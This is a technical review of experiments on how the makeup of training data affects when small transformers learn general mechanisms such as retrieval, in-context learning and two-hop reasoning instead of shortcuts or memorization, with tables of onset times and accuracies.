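Liao and Liang (2026) report the most detailed timing data in *Shortcut Before Circuit*. They trained transformers with 26.1 million parameters on an artificial language whose statements assign values to attributes of objects. A document might state several times that a certain door is red, later state once that it is blue, and end by asking for the door's colour. The correct answer is the latest value, blue. Statements about different objects and attributes appear in between. Each document has 45 to 55 statements, and its values are newly drawn, so a model has to find the answer in the context.

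Liao and Liang varied the documents' redundancy, which is the nominal number of copies of the old value (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16), and the distance from the final update to the question, drawn from one of five ranges. They ran three seeds for each of the 25 combinations, for a total of 75 runs of 16,000 steps each.

The general mechanism is retrieval: match the object and attribute in the question to earlier statements and copy the right value. The shortcut is to copy whatever value stands at a fixed distance from the end. Every statement takes four tokens, in the order object, attribute, value, separator, and the question takes four more. If D statements come between the update and the question, the answer is the token at position 4 + 4D + 1 + 1 = 4D + 6, counting back from the end. Document length drops out of the formula. A rule that always copies from one position is therefore right for only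 one value of D. Since all distances in a range are equally likely, its accuracy cannot exceed

1 / (number of possible distances)

This ceiling is 33% for the ranges 1–3 and 2–4, 14% for 2–8, 11% for 4–12 and 6% for 8–24. It holds as long as nothing else in the document predicts D, and Liao and Liang checked that document length does not predict it.

In two runs with three possible distances, models plateaued close to this ceiling, with accuracies of 32.55% and 32.53%, within about 2% of the maximum. Both runs had only two copies of the old value, a setting that Liao and Liang excluded from their main analysis. With more possible distances, models reached around 70% of the ceiling at best. A separate test confirmed that models on the plateau lacked retrieval. When a document restates a value for the same object and attribute, a model with retrieval can predict the restated value, but these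 models got at most 4.6% right.

Liao and Liang excluded this condition because four of its five runs did not learn retrieval within 12,000 steps. Three of these ended on the positional rule, and the other learned neither solution. All 75 runs in the main analysis reached an accuracy of at least 0.999, but that analysis covered only conditions in which retrieval had time to form. Whether retrieval forms in time also depends on the architecture. When they halved the initial scale of a normalization in the attention layers, two runs with three copies failed to learn retrieval in 16,000 steps, while two runs with 16 copies still learned it within 1,000.

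### Whether redundancy works through the shortcut

Retrieval emerged abruptly, and much earlier when documents were more redundant. Liao and Liang dated its onset by the steepest drop in training loss and used the test on restated values to confirm that retrieval had formed. The table gives the average onset step for each seed across the five distance ranges. Two averages for seed 2 leave out runs in which the learning-rate schedule obscured the drop. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on the paper's reported averages, of how many values in a document repeat an earlier value for the same object and attribute.

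| Copies of the old value | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Repeated values per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 | 4,220 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 | 1,960 | 22 |
| 8 | 740 | 1,180 | 820 | 30 |
| 12 | 400 | 420 | 400 | 35 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 | 375 | 38 |

The model learns retrieval from repeated values, because the loss covers every token in the document and only retrieval can predict those values reliably. Documents with three copies contain about a third as many repeated values as documents with 16. Dilution would therefore delay retrieval by a factor of about three, but the measured delay was a factor of 11 to 15.

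The delay may exceed the dilution for reasons that have little to do with the shortcut. More copies also give each retrieval more places in the context to find the right value, and in the waiting-time model of Zucchet and colleagues, the plateau shortens in proportion to the number of copies. Because some copies did not fit into the document, the average number was 2.3 in the three-copy setting and 8.1 in the 16-copy setting, a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying this ratio by the threefold dilution gives a delay of about 11 times, without any competition from the positional rule. This estimate is crude because it applies a formula for a much simpler network.

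The shortcut is also equally useful at every level of redundancy, because its ceiling depends only on the range of distances. If the shortcut were holding retrieval back, retrieval should form later in the ranges where that ceiling is higher. With three copies, retrieval in seed 0 began to form at step 7,500 for the range 1–3, where the ceiling is 33%, and at step 3,400 for the range 8–24, where it is 6%. In seed 1 the order was reversed, with onsets at step 6,100 for the range 1–3 and step 9,600 for 8–24. Liao and Liang also ran a series with three copies in which the ceiling was always 11%. In its longest-distance setting, the loss dropped most steeply at steps 1,400, 6,500 and 10,100 in the three seeds, so chance has a large effect on timing even when the ceiling is fixed.

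Liao and Liang say their results are consistent with a race between retrieval and the shortcut, but that they did not isolate this as the cause. The results fit a simpler explanation just as well, in which low redundancy makes retrieval slow to form and the model uses the positional rule in the meantime. The experiment also varied statistics within each document, not the share of each source in a mixture. It therefore shows that the data can shift onset by more than a factor of ten, but not how changing the mixture weights would affect it.

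### Why the timing repeats but the rule does not

A model that can retrieve values still needs a rule for choosing between red and blue. It could take the latest value or the rarest one. In this language the new value appears once and the old one usually appears several times. If only one copy of the old value remains, the rarity rule breaks the tie in favour of the later value. The two rules therefore give the same answer on every training document.

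To tell them apart, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the old value appeared only once and the new value several times. The latest value was still correct, but the old value was now the rarest. They measured the share of documents in which the edit moved the model's probabilities towards the old value, as the rarity rule predicts.

This share varied widely between runs that differed only in seed. For three copies and distances of 4 to 12, the share was 10%, 48% and 98%, although sampling error was at most 2.5 percentage points. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the share differed by more than 30 points between seeds. Someone with only one of these runs could have concluded with high statistical confidence that the model preferred rare values, or the opposite.

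The training loss explains the contrast with timing. Before retrieval forms, the model gets most answers wrong, so learning retrieval would lower the loss in every run, and redundancy affects how quickly the model learns it. After retrieval forms, a model that uses recency and a model that uses rarity have the same loss on every training document. Switching rules would not lower the loss, so small differences in initial weights or data order can decide which rule a run uses. However, the timing is reproducible only as an average for each level of redundancy. With three copies, individual onsets ranged from 1,900 to 9,600 steps.

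The preference could even change within a run. In one run with three copies, retrieval had formed by step 5,000, but the share of documents with a rarity-type response rose from 34% at step 10,000 to 86% at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss showed no sudden drop. Tests made before retrieval formed were even more misleading. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last such test gave a share below 20%, which looks like a clear preference for frequent values, although the model could not yet retrieve anything.

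The data can influence which rule a model learns even when both rules give equal loss. The distribution of gaps had this effect in Kawata and colleagues' experiments, and redundancy may have had a similar but weaker effect in Liao and Liang's. The average share of rarity-type responses rose from 48% with three copies to 96% with 12, then fell to 88% with 16. If redundancy does have an effect, it changes how likely a model is to learn each rule but doesn't determine the result of any one run. A stronger test would compare these runs with control runs in which recency and rarity sometimes give different answers during training, but Liao and Liang had none.

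## Controlled experiments in which easier data bring the general mechanism forward

An easier solution sometimes makes the general mechanism emerge earlier. In the waiting-time model, repeated vectors shortened the plateau because they needed the same attention pattern as the other vectors. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the availability of another solution made in-context learning appear quickly in a small transformer, but that solution later displaced it.

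### A task with several solutions

Each training sequence contains two labelled images followed by a query image, whose label the model must predict. The images are handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings per class, and each class keeps the same label throughout training. One of the two labelled images always belongs to the query's class, a design that Singh and colleagues took from earlier work by Chan and colleagues.

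A model can solve this task by in-context learning, finding the image in the prompt that matches the query and copying the label beside it. It can also use in-weights learning, recalling the label from training and ignoring the prompt. Or it can combine the two, using its stored associations to pick which of the two labels in the prompt belongs to the query, then copying that label. This hybrid strategy fails if the right label is missing from the prompt.

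All of these give the right answer on the training data, so Singh and colleagues built four out-of-distribution tests.

| Test | Change to the prompt | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The labels are 0 and 1 instead of the trained ones | Above chance only with in-context learning |
| In-weights | Neither the query's class nor its label appears | Above chance only with pure recall |
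| Hybrid | The right label appears, but beside an image of another class | Above chance with stored associations |
| Flip | The two images have each other's labels | 100% for in-context learning, 0% for the hybrid |

Except on the in-weights test, they scored only the choice between the two labels in the prompt, so guessing gives 50%.

The model was a two-layer, attention-only transformer. In-context learning dominated after about 3 million sequences and coexisted with the hybrid until about 20 million, while the flip score fell towards zero. By the end of training, in-context learning had disappeared and the model scored 98.7% on the hybrid test. Pure recall hardly developed. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the in-weights test was 0.08%, against 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. The rise and fall of in-context learning within a run is called transience, and a model tested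 only at the end would appear never to have had the ability.

### The part that both strategies use

In-context learning in this network relies on an induction head, whose first layer records at each label's position which image came before it. In the hybrid, the first-layer heads at a label's position attend to the label itself, and the second layer attends from the query to the label that the query's class had in training. In both cases, the second layer picks a label in the prompt and copies it to the output.

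Singh and colleagues tested whether the two strategies share this layer by recombining weights from different moments of the same run. They replaced the second layer and output weights of every earlier checkpoint with those from the end of training. After the initial flat stretch, the recombined models behaved almost exactly like the originals, including when in-context learning dominated. When they fixed the first layer at a given checkpoint and let the other weights change as they had in the original run, behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The switch from one strategy to the other therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

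### Why data that require in-context learning stall

Singh and colleagues then trained a network on data that only in-context learning can solve, by giving each class a new random label in every sequence. The network got stuck on a long plateau. If dilution were the explanation, this mixture should have been the best possible one for in-context learning, because every sequence requires it, whereas no sequence in the original data does.

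A likely reason is that each layer is of little use without the other. The second layer has nothing to match the query against until the first layer records which image came before each label, and that record does not improve the output until the second layer copies labels. On the original data, the second layer can start to lower the loss without the record by learning fixed associations. Even a one-layer transformer learned the hybrid, though it never learned in-context learning. Once the second layer copies labels, only the first layer's part remains to be learned.

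An experiment with copied weights supports this explanation. Singh and colleagues took the second layer and output weights from the end of a run on the original data, froze them in a new network, and trained the rest on the data that require in-context learning. In-context learning then emerged quickly, without the plateau. But the first network had used in-context learning earlier in its run, which might have shaped the copied weights.

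Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with donors trained only on sequences that the hybrid can solve and in-context learning cannot. In-context learning emerged with weights taken from about 10 million to 32 million sequences into that run, but not with earlier or later weights. The early donors had probably not yet learned to copy labels, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the late ones had become too specialized for the hybrid.

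This is strong evidence that training on the hybrid can build a part that in-context learning reuses, but weaker evidence about how much that part contributes to the speed-up on the original data. On the original data, in-context learning was already dominant after 3 million sequences, long before hybrid-only training had produced a usable second layer. In-context learning probably also helped train the shared layer. The transplant moved attention and output weights together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

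Singh and colleagues also took networks from the hybrid-only run and continued training them on the original data, which permit both strategies. In-context learning emerged and later faded, as before, when they started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when they started from late ones, because it adds little once the hybrid is complete. The same seems to happen in networks trained from scratch when the associations are quick to learn. In-context learning did not emerge with 1,600 classes and five drawings of each.

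The dependence is one-way. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning could not form, but the hybrid developed at nearly its usual pace.

### A loss function for help and competition

To show that these ingredients are enough to produce transience, Singh and colleagues replaced the transformer with four vectors, a, b, c and d, trained by gradient descent. Each vector has a target value, marked with an asterisk. The loss is

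L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

E₁ = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of the hybrid. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a mechanism contributes nothing if any of its vectors is zero. This represents a circuit that works only when all its parts do. The other features of the loss correspond to the findings about the transformer:

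- **Shared parts.** The vectors b and c appear in both errors and stand for the second layer. Training either mechanism improves them.
- **Competition.** The last term penalizes the network for having both a and d, which stand for the two uses of the first layer. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.
- **Unequal speeds.** In the simulations, a has 20 entries and d has 160, and larger vectors take longer to learn. In-context learning therefore forms first.
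- **Long-run preference.** Because the errors are multiplied, either mechanism can remove most of the loss. But with μ above zero, only the hybrid can remove all of it.

Suppose each error is scaled to run from 0 to 1, as is the competition term before it is multiplied by α. With μ = α = 0.1, as in the simulations, the loss is 1.1 with neither mechanism, 0.1 with in-context learning alone, 0.1 with both, and zero with the hybrid alone. In-context learning therefore removes over 90% of the loss early in training, but training does not end with it.

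The formula also shows how the hybrid takes over. The gradient that trains d through E₂ is proportional to E₁ + μ, which falls from 1.1 to 0.1 once in-context learning is complete. The hybrid therefore keeps training, but on a signal one-eleventh as strong. As d grows, the competition term shrinks a, which raises E₁ and strengthens the signal again, so d grows further. If μ is zero, the signal vanishes along with E₁, and the faster mechanism stays. Simulations with 12 seeds mostly followed this course, although in some the vectors never left the initial plateau.

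The factor of eleven should not be read as a prediction for transformers. If in-context learning weakened the hybrid's training that much, blocking in-context learning should have made the hybrid emerge earlier, but doing so hardly changed the hybrid's timing in the experiment.

### Making in-context learning persist

According to the toy model, in-context learning should persist if the hybrid has no advantage in the long run. Singh and colleagues reasoned that the hybrid has an advantage because it links the query to a fixed label, while in-context learning has to match the query to a drawing that varies. They removed this variation by including the query's exact drawing in the prompt. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the hybrid's task was unchanged. In-context learning now persisted, and the flip score converged to 100%.

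The result also held in a 12-layer transformer with eight labelled images per prompt, three of them identical to the query. The evidence there is less complete because in-context learning was declining in the comparison run but had not fully faded. Finding an identical image is also easier than recognizing a new drawing of the same character, so the intervention may have preserved a narrower mechanism.

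Small changes to the setup can also affect whether in-context learning appears and persists. Two-layer networks with other common ways of encoding position did not develop in-context learning on this task. With feedforward layers and five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then came back.

Other research shows that transience alone is not evidence of shared circuits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in settings where induction heads never form, including a one-layer transformer. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found it in kernel machines, which combine fixed features and cannot build circuits. The kernel machines had to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt, and all training prompts used functions from a limited pool. As the number of training examples grew,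 the kernel machine first approximated ordinary regression, which works for any linear function, and then moved towards recognizing the functions in the pool. Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a learner that picks up simple components first reaches the general solution before the memorizing one. The evidence for a shared second layer in Singh and colleagues' network therefore comes from the transplants, and the rise and fall of the curve adds little.

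### Repetition inside and across prompts

Repeating data is a simpler way to make a task easier. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on associative recall, in which a prompt lists key-value pairs of tokens and ends with one of the keys, and the model has to give that key's value. They defined onset as the training step at which accuracy reached 5% on test prompts without repetition. In-context repetition, where the queried pair appears several times in a prompt, brought onset forward by a factor of up to 4. Cross-sample repetition, where two particular keys are queried more often than the others, brought it forward by a factor of up to 2.

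In-context repetition also creates a shortcut. All other keys appear at most once, so whenever the queried key appears at least twice, the right answer is the most frequent value in the prompt, which a model can find without using the query. Accuracy on the training distribution always rose sooner with more repetition, but with too much, models learned strategies that failed on the test.

Prompts that rule out this shortcut quickly become rare as repetition increases. Each position in the prompt receives the queried pair with a fixed probability, chosen so that the pair appears B times on average. For prompts with 32 pairs, this implies that the queried pair appears exactly once in 27% of training prompts when B = 2, 6% when B = 4 and 0.1% when B = 8. Even with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise late in training, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to the few remaining prompts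 without repetition.

### Repeated arithmetic examples

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, repeated whole training examples instead of parts of a prompt. They trained transformers on arithmetic problems, keeping the total number of training examples fixed and varying how many were distinct. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, scored by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could recognize. After about a billion examples, models that had almost never seen the same example twice recognized 27 divisors, while models with 25 million distinct examples, each used about 42 times, recognized 62. But models with only one million distinct examples overfitted and stopped at 21.

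For multiplication modulo 67, repetition determined whether the ability appeared within the run. The table shows how many models reached 99% accuracy after 600 million training examples.

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Models that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 0 of 30 |

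The zero for models with 100 million distinct examples partly reflects late onset. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 such models learned the task. None of the models with unlimited data learned it, even with the longer training.

A mixture of repeated and fresh data worked better still. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a small fixed set and generated the rest afresh. With 50,000 examples in the fixed set, models recognized 67 divisors after 600 million training examples, compared with 25 for fresh data alone. For multiplication, with 2.5 million examples in the fixed set, 15 of 26 models learned the task, compared with none of 30. Charton and Kempe chose the repeated examples at random, so they were no simpler than the others, and choosing easier ones brought little or no improvement. But each batch had to contain both repeated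 and fresh examples, because models trained with the same mixture weights but only one kind of example per batch never recognized more than 15 divisors.

These gains may not have the same explanation as Singh and colleagues' result, in which repeated examples train a part that all examples need. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on several artificial tasks, even when every step used the whole dataset. On one of them, predicting the product of 6 unknown entries among 20, training on 16,384 examples took 1,500 steps, while training on all of the roughly one million possible inputs took over 2,000. A small set with random labels gave a speed-up comparable to one with correct labels, even though random labels cannot teach a network anything about the task.

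Their explanation is that a small sample has chance imbalances, which repetition reinforces. These imbalances make some layers grow faster relative to others, and the better balance between layers speeds up the learning of useful features. Adjusting the initial scale or learning rate of individual layers substantially reduced the advantage of small datasets. Repetition may therefore help partly by compensating for poorly chosen settings, and its benefit could be smaller in a well-tuned run. However, layer growth alone does not readily explain the transplant results of Singh and colleagues, since the second layer stopped being useful after longer training on the hybrid.

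### Over-represented people in a fact-learning task

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) show the link between repetition and a reusable part more clearly in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer, and tested it on new wordings of the same facts. The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn which values belonged to which person. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

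During the plateau, the network forms attention patterns that connect an attribute to the person's name. To test whether these patterns are the bottleneck, the researchers trained a new network from scratch but gave it the attention patterns of a network that had passed the plateau. The new network had no plateau. Facts about every person require the same patterns, so training often on facts about a few people should help the network learn facts about everyone.

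Showing some people more often than others shortened the plateau, but the model then took longer to learn the facts themselves, because rare people appeared less often. The researchers made the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^(−a), where a = 0 treats everyone equally and a = 1 is highly unequal. The plateau was shortest for a between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. In one run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. After 16,000 steps, the model knew the facts about these 8,000 but got only around 50% right for the other 120,000. A short calculation explains the gap, since the model had seen each frequent person about 89 times and each of the others about 11 times, compared with 16 if everyone had appeared equally often.

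Starting with a subset of people and then switching to the full population avoids much of this drawback. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. A control model trained on 83,000 people for the whole run learned 97.7% of their facts, which amounts to 63.3% for the full population. The schedule therefore did more than concentrate training on fewer people, although each of these figures comes from a single seed.

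### When easier data help and when they hurt

Easier data can bring the general mechanism forward by training a part that it reuses, but the same data may train another part in the wrong direction. Early in the fact-learning network's run, at steps 500 and 1,000, its attention patterns were worse for a new network than untrained ones. The model was still learning general frequencies, so it attended to the words that indicate the type of attribute and gave little attention to the name. Similarly, in Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, single-token statistics first push the earlier layer towards the wrong position. In Singh and colleagues' network, the hybrid helps the general mechanism in the second layer but competes with it in the first. The ease of the additional data is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will speed up the general mechanism.

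Even when the general mechanism can reuse part of the easier solution, the easier solution does harm if it is complete before the general mechanism has formed, because little loss is then left to reduce. It also does harm if it remains better in the long run, but in that case the general mechanism emerges early and then fades. A mixture with this outcome would look like a success if only onset were measured and a failure if only final performance were.

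To look for a reusable part before committing to a mixture, an experimenter can train a small network on the easier data alone, transplant some of its layers into a new network, and measure when the capability emerges on data that require the general mechanism. The donor weights should come from several points in training, because in Singh and colleagues' experiment a single checkpoint from before 10 million sequences or after 32 million would have suggested that the two strategies had nothing in common.

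## Experiments that vary the share of examples requiring a rule

A network can fit its training data without learning a general rule, by memorizing the answer for each example or class. This works well when a few items recur often, but the network must store many more answers when many items appear rarely or combine in many ways. Researchers have varied the balance between these conditions in image labelling, factual questions, grammar and Markov chains, and in each case it affected whether and when a general mechanism appeared.

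### Bursts and rare classes

Singh and colleagues adapted their character-labelling task from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). In the original version, which also has fixed labels, eight labelled images precede the query. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight images belong to the query's class. Another three belong to a second class, so copying the most common label does not work. In a non-bursty sequence, the images are chosen at random, and with 1,600 classes the query's class is among them only about 0.5% of the time. A model can therefore use recall from its weights to label the query in any sequence, but can use in-context learning almost only in bursty ones.

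Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning on new classes and weakened recall. With that share held at 90%, increasing the number of classes had the same two effects. Chan and colleagues went from 100 classes to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the characters. More classes make each class rarer, but this does not fully explain the weaker recall. Even at the same number of appearances per class, recall developed much more slowly with 1,600 classes. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many classes. It also depended on the architecture, since recurrent networks, which lack attention, never rose above the chance level of 50%.

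When all classes were equally common, no model kept both in-context learning and recall of the training classes. Chan and colleagues then made class frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, with 12,800 classes. At α = 0, models learned in context and recalled nothing. As α grew, they recalled the common classes and lost in-context learning. At α = 1 they did both well, although they never memorized the rare classes at any α. The formula implies that the ten most common classes supply 0.1% of draws at α = 0, 29% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Of these three values, only α = 1 seems to repeat the common classes often enough for models to memorize them while still drawing many examples from rare classes, for which the context is the better guide. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues note that the best value may depend on the training setup.

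These results are accuracies at various points in training, not onset times. The choice of point matters because in some runs in-context learning appeared early and then declined, a pattern Singh and colleagues later traced to the hybrid strategy.

### The ratio of combined facts to single facts

The experiments in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) are more informative about timing. They use two-hop questions, which combine two facts. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, a model should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. The artificial dataset has 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. The training data contain all of these, plus some of the two-hop facts that follow from 38,000 of them. The ratio φ is the number of two-hop facts in training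 divided by those 38,000. The main test uses two-hop facts left out of training.

At φ = 7.2, an eight-layer transformer fitted over 99% of its training facts within about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen two-hop facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. At φ = 18, accuracy on unseen facts reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data, so the delay almost disappeared.

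Wang and colleagues explain the effect by how much each solution has to store. Memorizing requires storing every fact in the training data separately. The general mechanism stores one copy of the single facts in the lower layers, which find Michelle, and a second copy in the upper layers, which find her year of birth, so it needs at most two copies of the single facts, however many two-hop facts there are. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make generalization happen earlier.

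The table works out what each ratio implies for the graph of 2,000 entities.

| Ratio φ | Two-hop share of training facts | Share of possible two-hop facts in training | Entries for memorizing, relative to the general mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 84% | 28% | 3.1× |
| 7.2 | 87% | 38% | 4.0× |
| 12.6 | 92% | 66% | 6.7× |
| 18 | 94% | 95% | 9.3× |

This is why a ratio can matter more than a count. With ten times as many entities at the same φ, both solutions need ten times as many entries, so the general mechanism's storage advantage stays the same. The mixture weight is also a poor measure of this advantage, which triples while the two-hop share rises only from 84% to 94%.

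Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the number of entities at φ = 9. The gap between fitting the training data and generalizing hardly changed when measured in epochs, or passes through the data. But with a fixed batch size, an epoch of twice as much data takes twice as many steps, so the larger datasets still needed more steps to generalize. The ratio therefore seems to determine by how many epochs generalization lags behind memorization.

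The third column of the table points to another possible cause, the share of all possible combinations that the model sees in training. Because every entity has 20 relations, raising φ also raises this share, while changing the number of entities leaves it constant. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of φ from the effect of this share. Varying the number of relations per entity while keeping φ constant would separate them.

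### Facts that training never combines

Raising the ratio did not help with the remaining 2,000 facts, which appear in the training data only on their own. On questions that combine two of these facts, accuracy stayed at zero at every ratio, and at φ = 7.2 it was still zero after 2 million steps. The storage account predicts this failure, because training leads the upper layers to store a fact only if it serves as a second hop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment at φ = 7.2 and tested the two hops separately. Models generalized when only the first fact had never been combined with another in training, though later than they did for familiar facts. They stayed near chance when the second fact had never been combined. The models of Wang and colleagues did generalize to uncombined facts on questions that compare two entities, such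 as which of two people is older, where a model can look up both facts in the same layers.

Changing the format of the data can remove the failure without changing φ. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept φ at 12.6 and showed each individual fact a second time, behind a placeholder token that moved it into the position of a second hop. On a smaller graph of 200 entities, accuracy on combinations of uncombined facts rose from near zero to 100%. It did not rise when only the uncombined facts appeared in the new format, so the format apparently has to link them to facts the model has already learned to combine. On the full-size graph, generalization began later and was still incomplete when training ended, so the density of the graph also matters. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the architecture, making the lower and upper layers share their weights, and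 accuracy reached 84% on questions in which both facts were uncombined.

The same divide appears in real questions. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia, where φ is only about 0.5. Adding facts generated by a language model raised φ to 8 for comparison questions and 6.25 for questions that chain facts. In the structured version of the data, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 59% to 96% on comparisons but only from 3% to 7% on chained questions. The model still got 93% on chained questions when the facts had appeared in other combinations during training. The paper's headline figure of 95–100% therefore applies to comparisons and not to chains. Even the comparison result does not isolate the effect of φ, because the number of facts also grew, from 180 to 9,000.

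Abramov and colleagues chose their ratios to exceed a threshold of 3.6, which they attribute to Wang and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues describe a range of speeds, so any threshold drawn from their curves depends on how long one is willing to train.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the long wait is justified. The researchers used a transformer with shared layers, which can eventually handle uncombined facts. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps, but its answers on combinations of uncombined facts stabilized only after a million. In a second run, the training data also paired each of these facts with familiar ones, both as first hop and as second hop. That model reached equivalent performance within 300,000 steps. Both models identified the intermediate entity, Michelle in the example, in their middle layers, and they did about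 equally well when the researchers later taught them new facts.

This is good evidence that enough combined data can replace the long delay, but the extra data also make the test easier, since every fact appears in a combination during training. The experiment also shows that a late rise in accuracy is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. When He and colleagues added pairings only for the second hop, accuracy again rose late, but the intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers, and the model could not combine new facts with old ones. Even the better models failed when a new fact had to serve as the second hop, so none of them had learned a rule that applies to every fact they had learned.

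### Sentence structure and the choice of a grammar rule

In the two-hop task, a model can memorise answers instead of learning the rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studies a choice between two rules, and varies both the share of the data that favours one of them and the variety of that data. One task is to turn a statement into a question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", to the front, while the correct, hierarchical rule moves "does", the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in training fits both rules. On the out-of-distribution test, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

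The unicorn sentence is centre-embedded, because a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end. Centre-embedded questions would reveal the correct rule, so the training data include centre-embedded sentences only in a second task, where the model copies a statement. Qin and colleagues fixed the data at 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements and varied the kinds of statement, with 50 seeds for each mixture. Without any centre-embedded statements, no model learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, models strongly favoured it. Qin and colleagues suggest that neighbouring words are a poor guide to the verb in such sentences, so a model must track the structure to predict the verb well. Models then seem to apply that structure to questions.

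Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones (500 examples out of 100,000) sharply lowered the median score. Models trained on 99% right-branching statements reliably learned the linear rule and scored 0%. Removing the remaining 1% of centre-embedded statements raised the score to about 25%, the level of random guessing, because the models no longer followed either rule.

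A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, allowed a more direct test because both sentence types can appear in it without revealing the rule. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% of a fixed total. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on out-of-distribution right-branching sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. By 50%, most succeeded on both.

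The number of different sentence structures mattered as well as the share. With all 50,000 statements centre-embedded, Qin and colleagues varied how many distinct syntax trees they contained. Below five trees, training was stable but the models memorized structures. A model trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with similar trees and guessed on the others. Between 5 and 20 trees, accuracy swung up and down during training. With at least 50, models reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. One memorized tree covers 10,000 statements when there are five trees but only 1,000 when there are 50, so memorizing becomes less efficient relative to learning the rule, as with φ.

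The mixture also affects when the capability emerges. On the original data, which mix both sentence types, every run first adopted the linear rule and scored 0%. Scores rose above zero only after the training loss had converged. Qin and colleagues attribute this delay to competition between the two types. They report that when one type dominates, the model adopts the corresponding rule without a gradual transition.

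### Why a model can generalize first and memorize later

In the two-hop task, memorization comes first and the rule later. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the reverse order in a version of the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues. They drew K ten-state chains before training and reused them, rather than drawing a new chain for every sequence. A two-layer transformer can predict by counting, which works for any chain, or by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalling its probabilities. Each strategy can use single-token or pair statistics, which gives four phases. The out-of-distribution test uses sequences from new chains.

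| Number of chains K | Course of training | Predictions on new chains after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-token counting, then recall based on single tokens, then on pairs | Poor |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Single-token counting, then pair counting, then recall based on pairs | Good for a time, then worse |
| Above about 7,000 | Single-token counting, then pair counting | Near the best possible |

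Above the lower boundary, pair counting begins after about the same number of steps whatever the value of K, because every sequence trains the same induction head, whichever chain it comes from. Adding chains does reduce the training that memorization receives, since only one sequence in K helps the network memorize a particular chain.

At the lower boundary, the two solutions form equally fast. In a simplified account by Gibson and colleagues, the network's output is a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions. Training gives more weight to whichever solution currently predicts better, and a solution with little weight receives little gradient. The solution that is better early in training can therefore prevail even if the other would eventually have been better. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of pair counting, and the boundary moved up by about a factor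 of two. Slowing a solution's learning does not change its final quality, so the boundary would not have moved if it depended only on final quality. Telling the network which chain it was reading sped up memorization and moved the boundary up tenfold.

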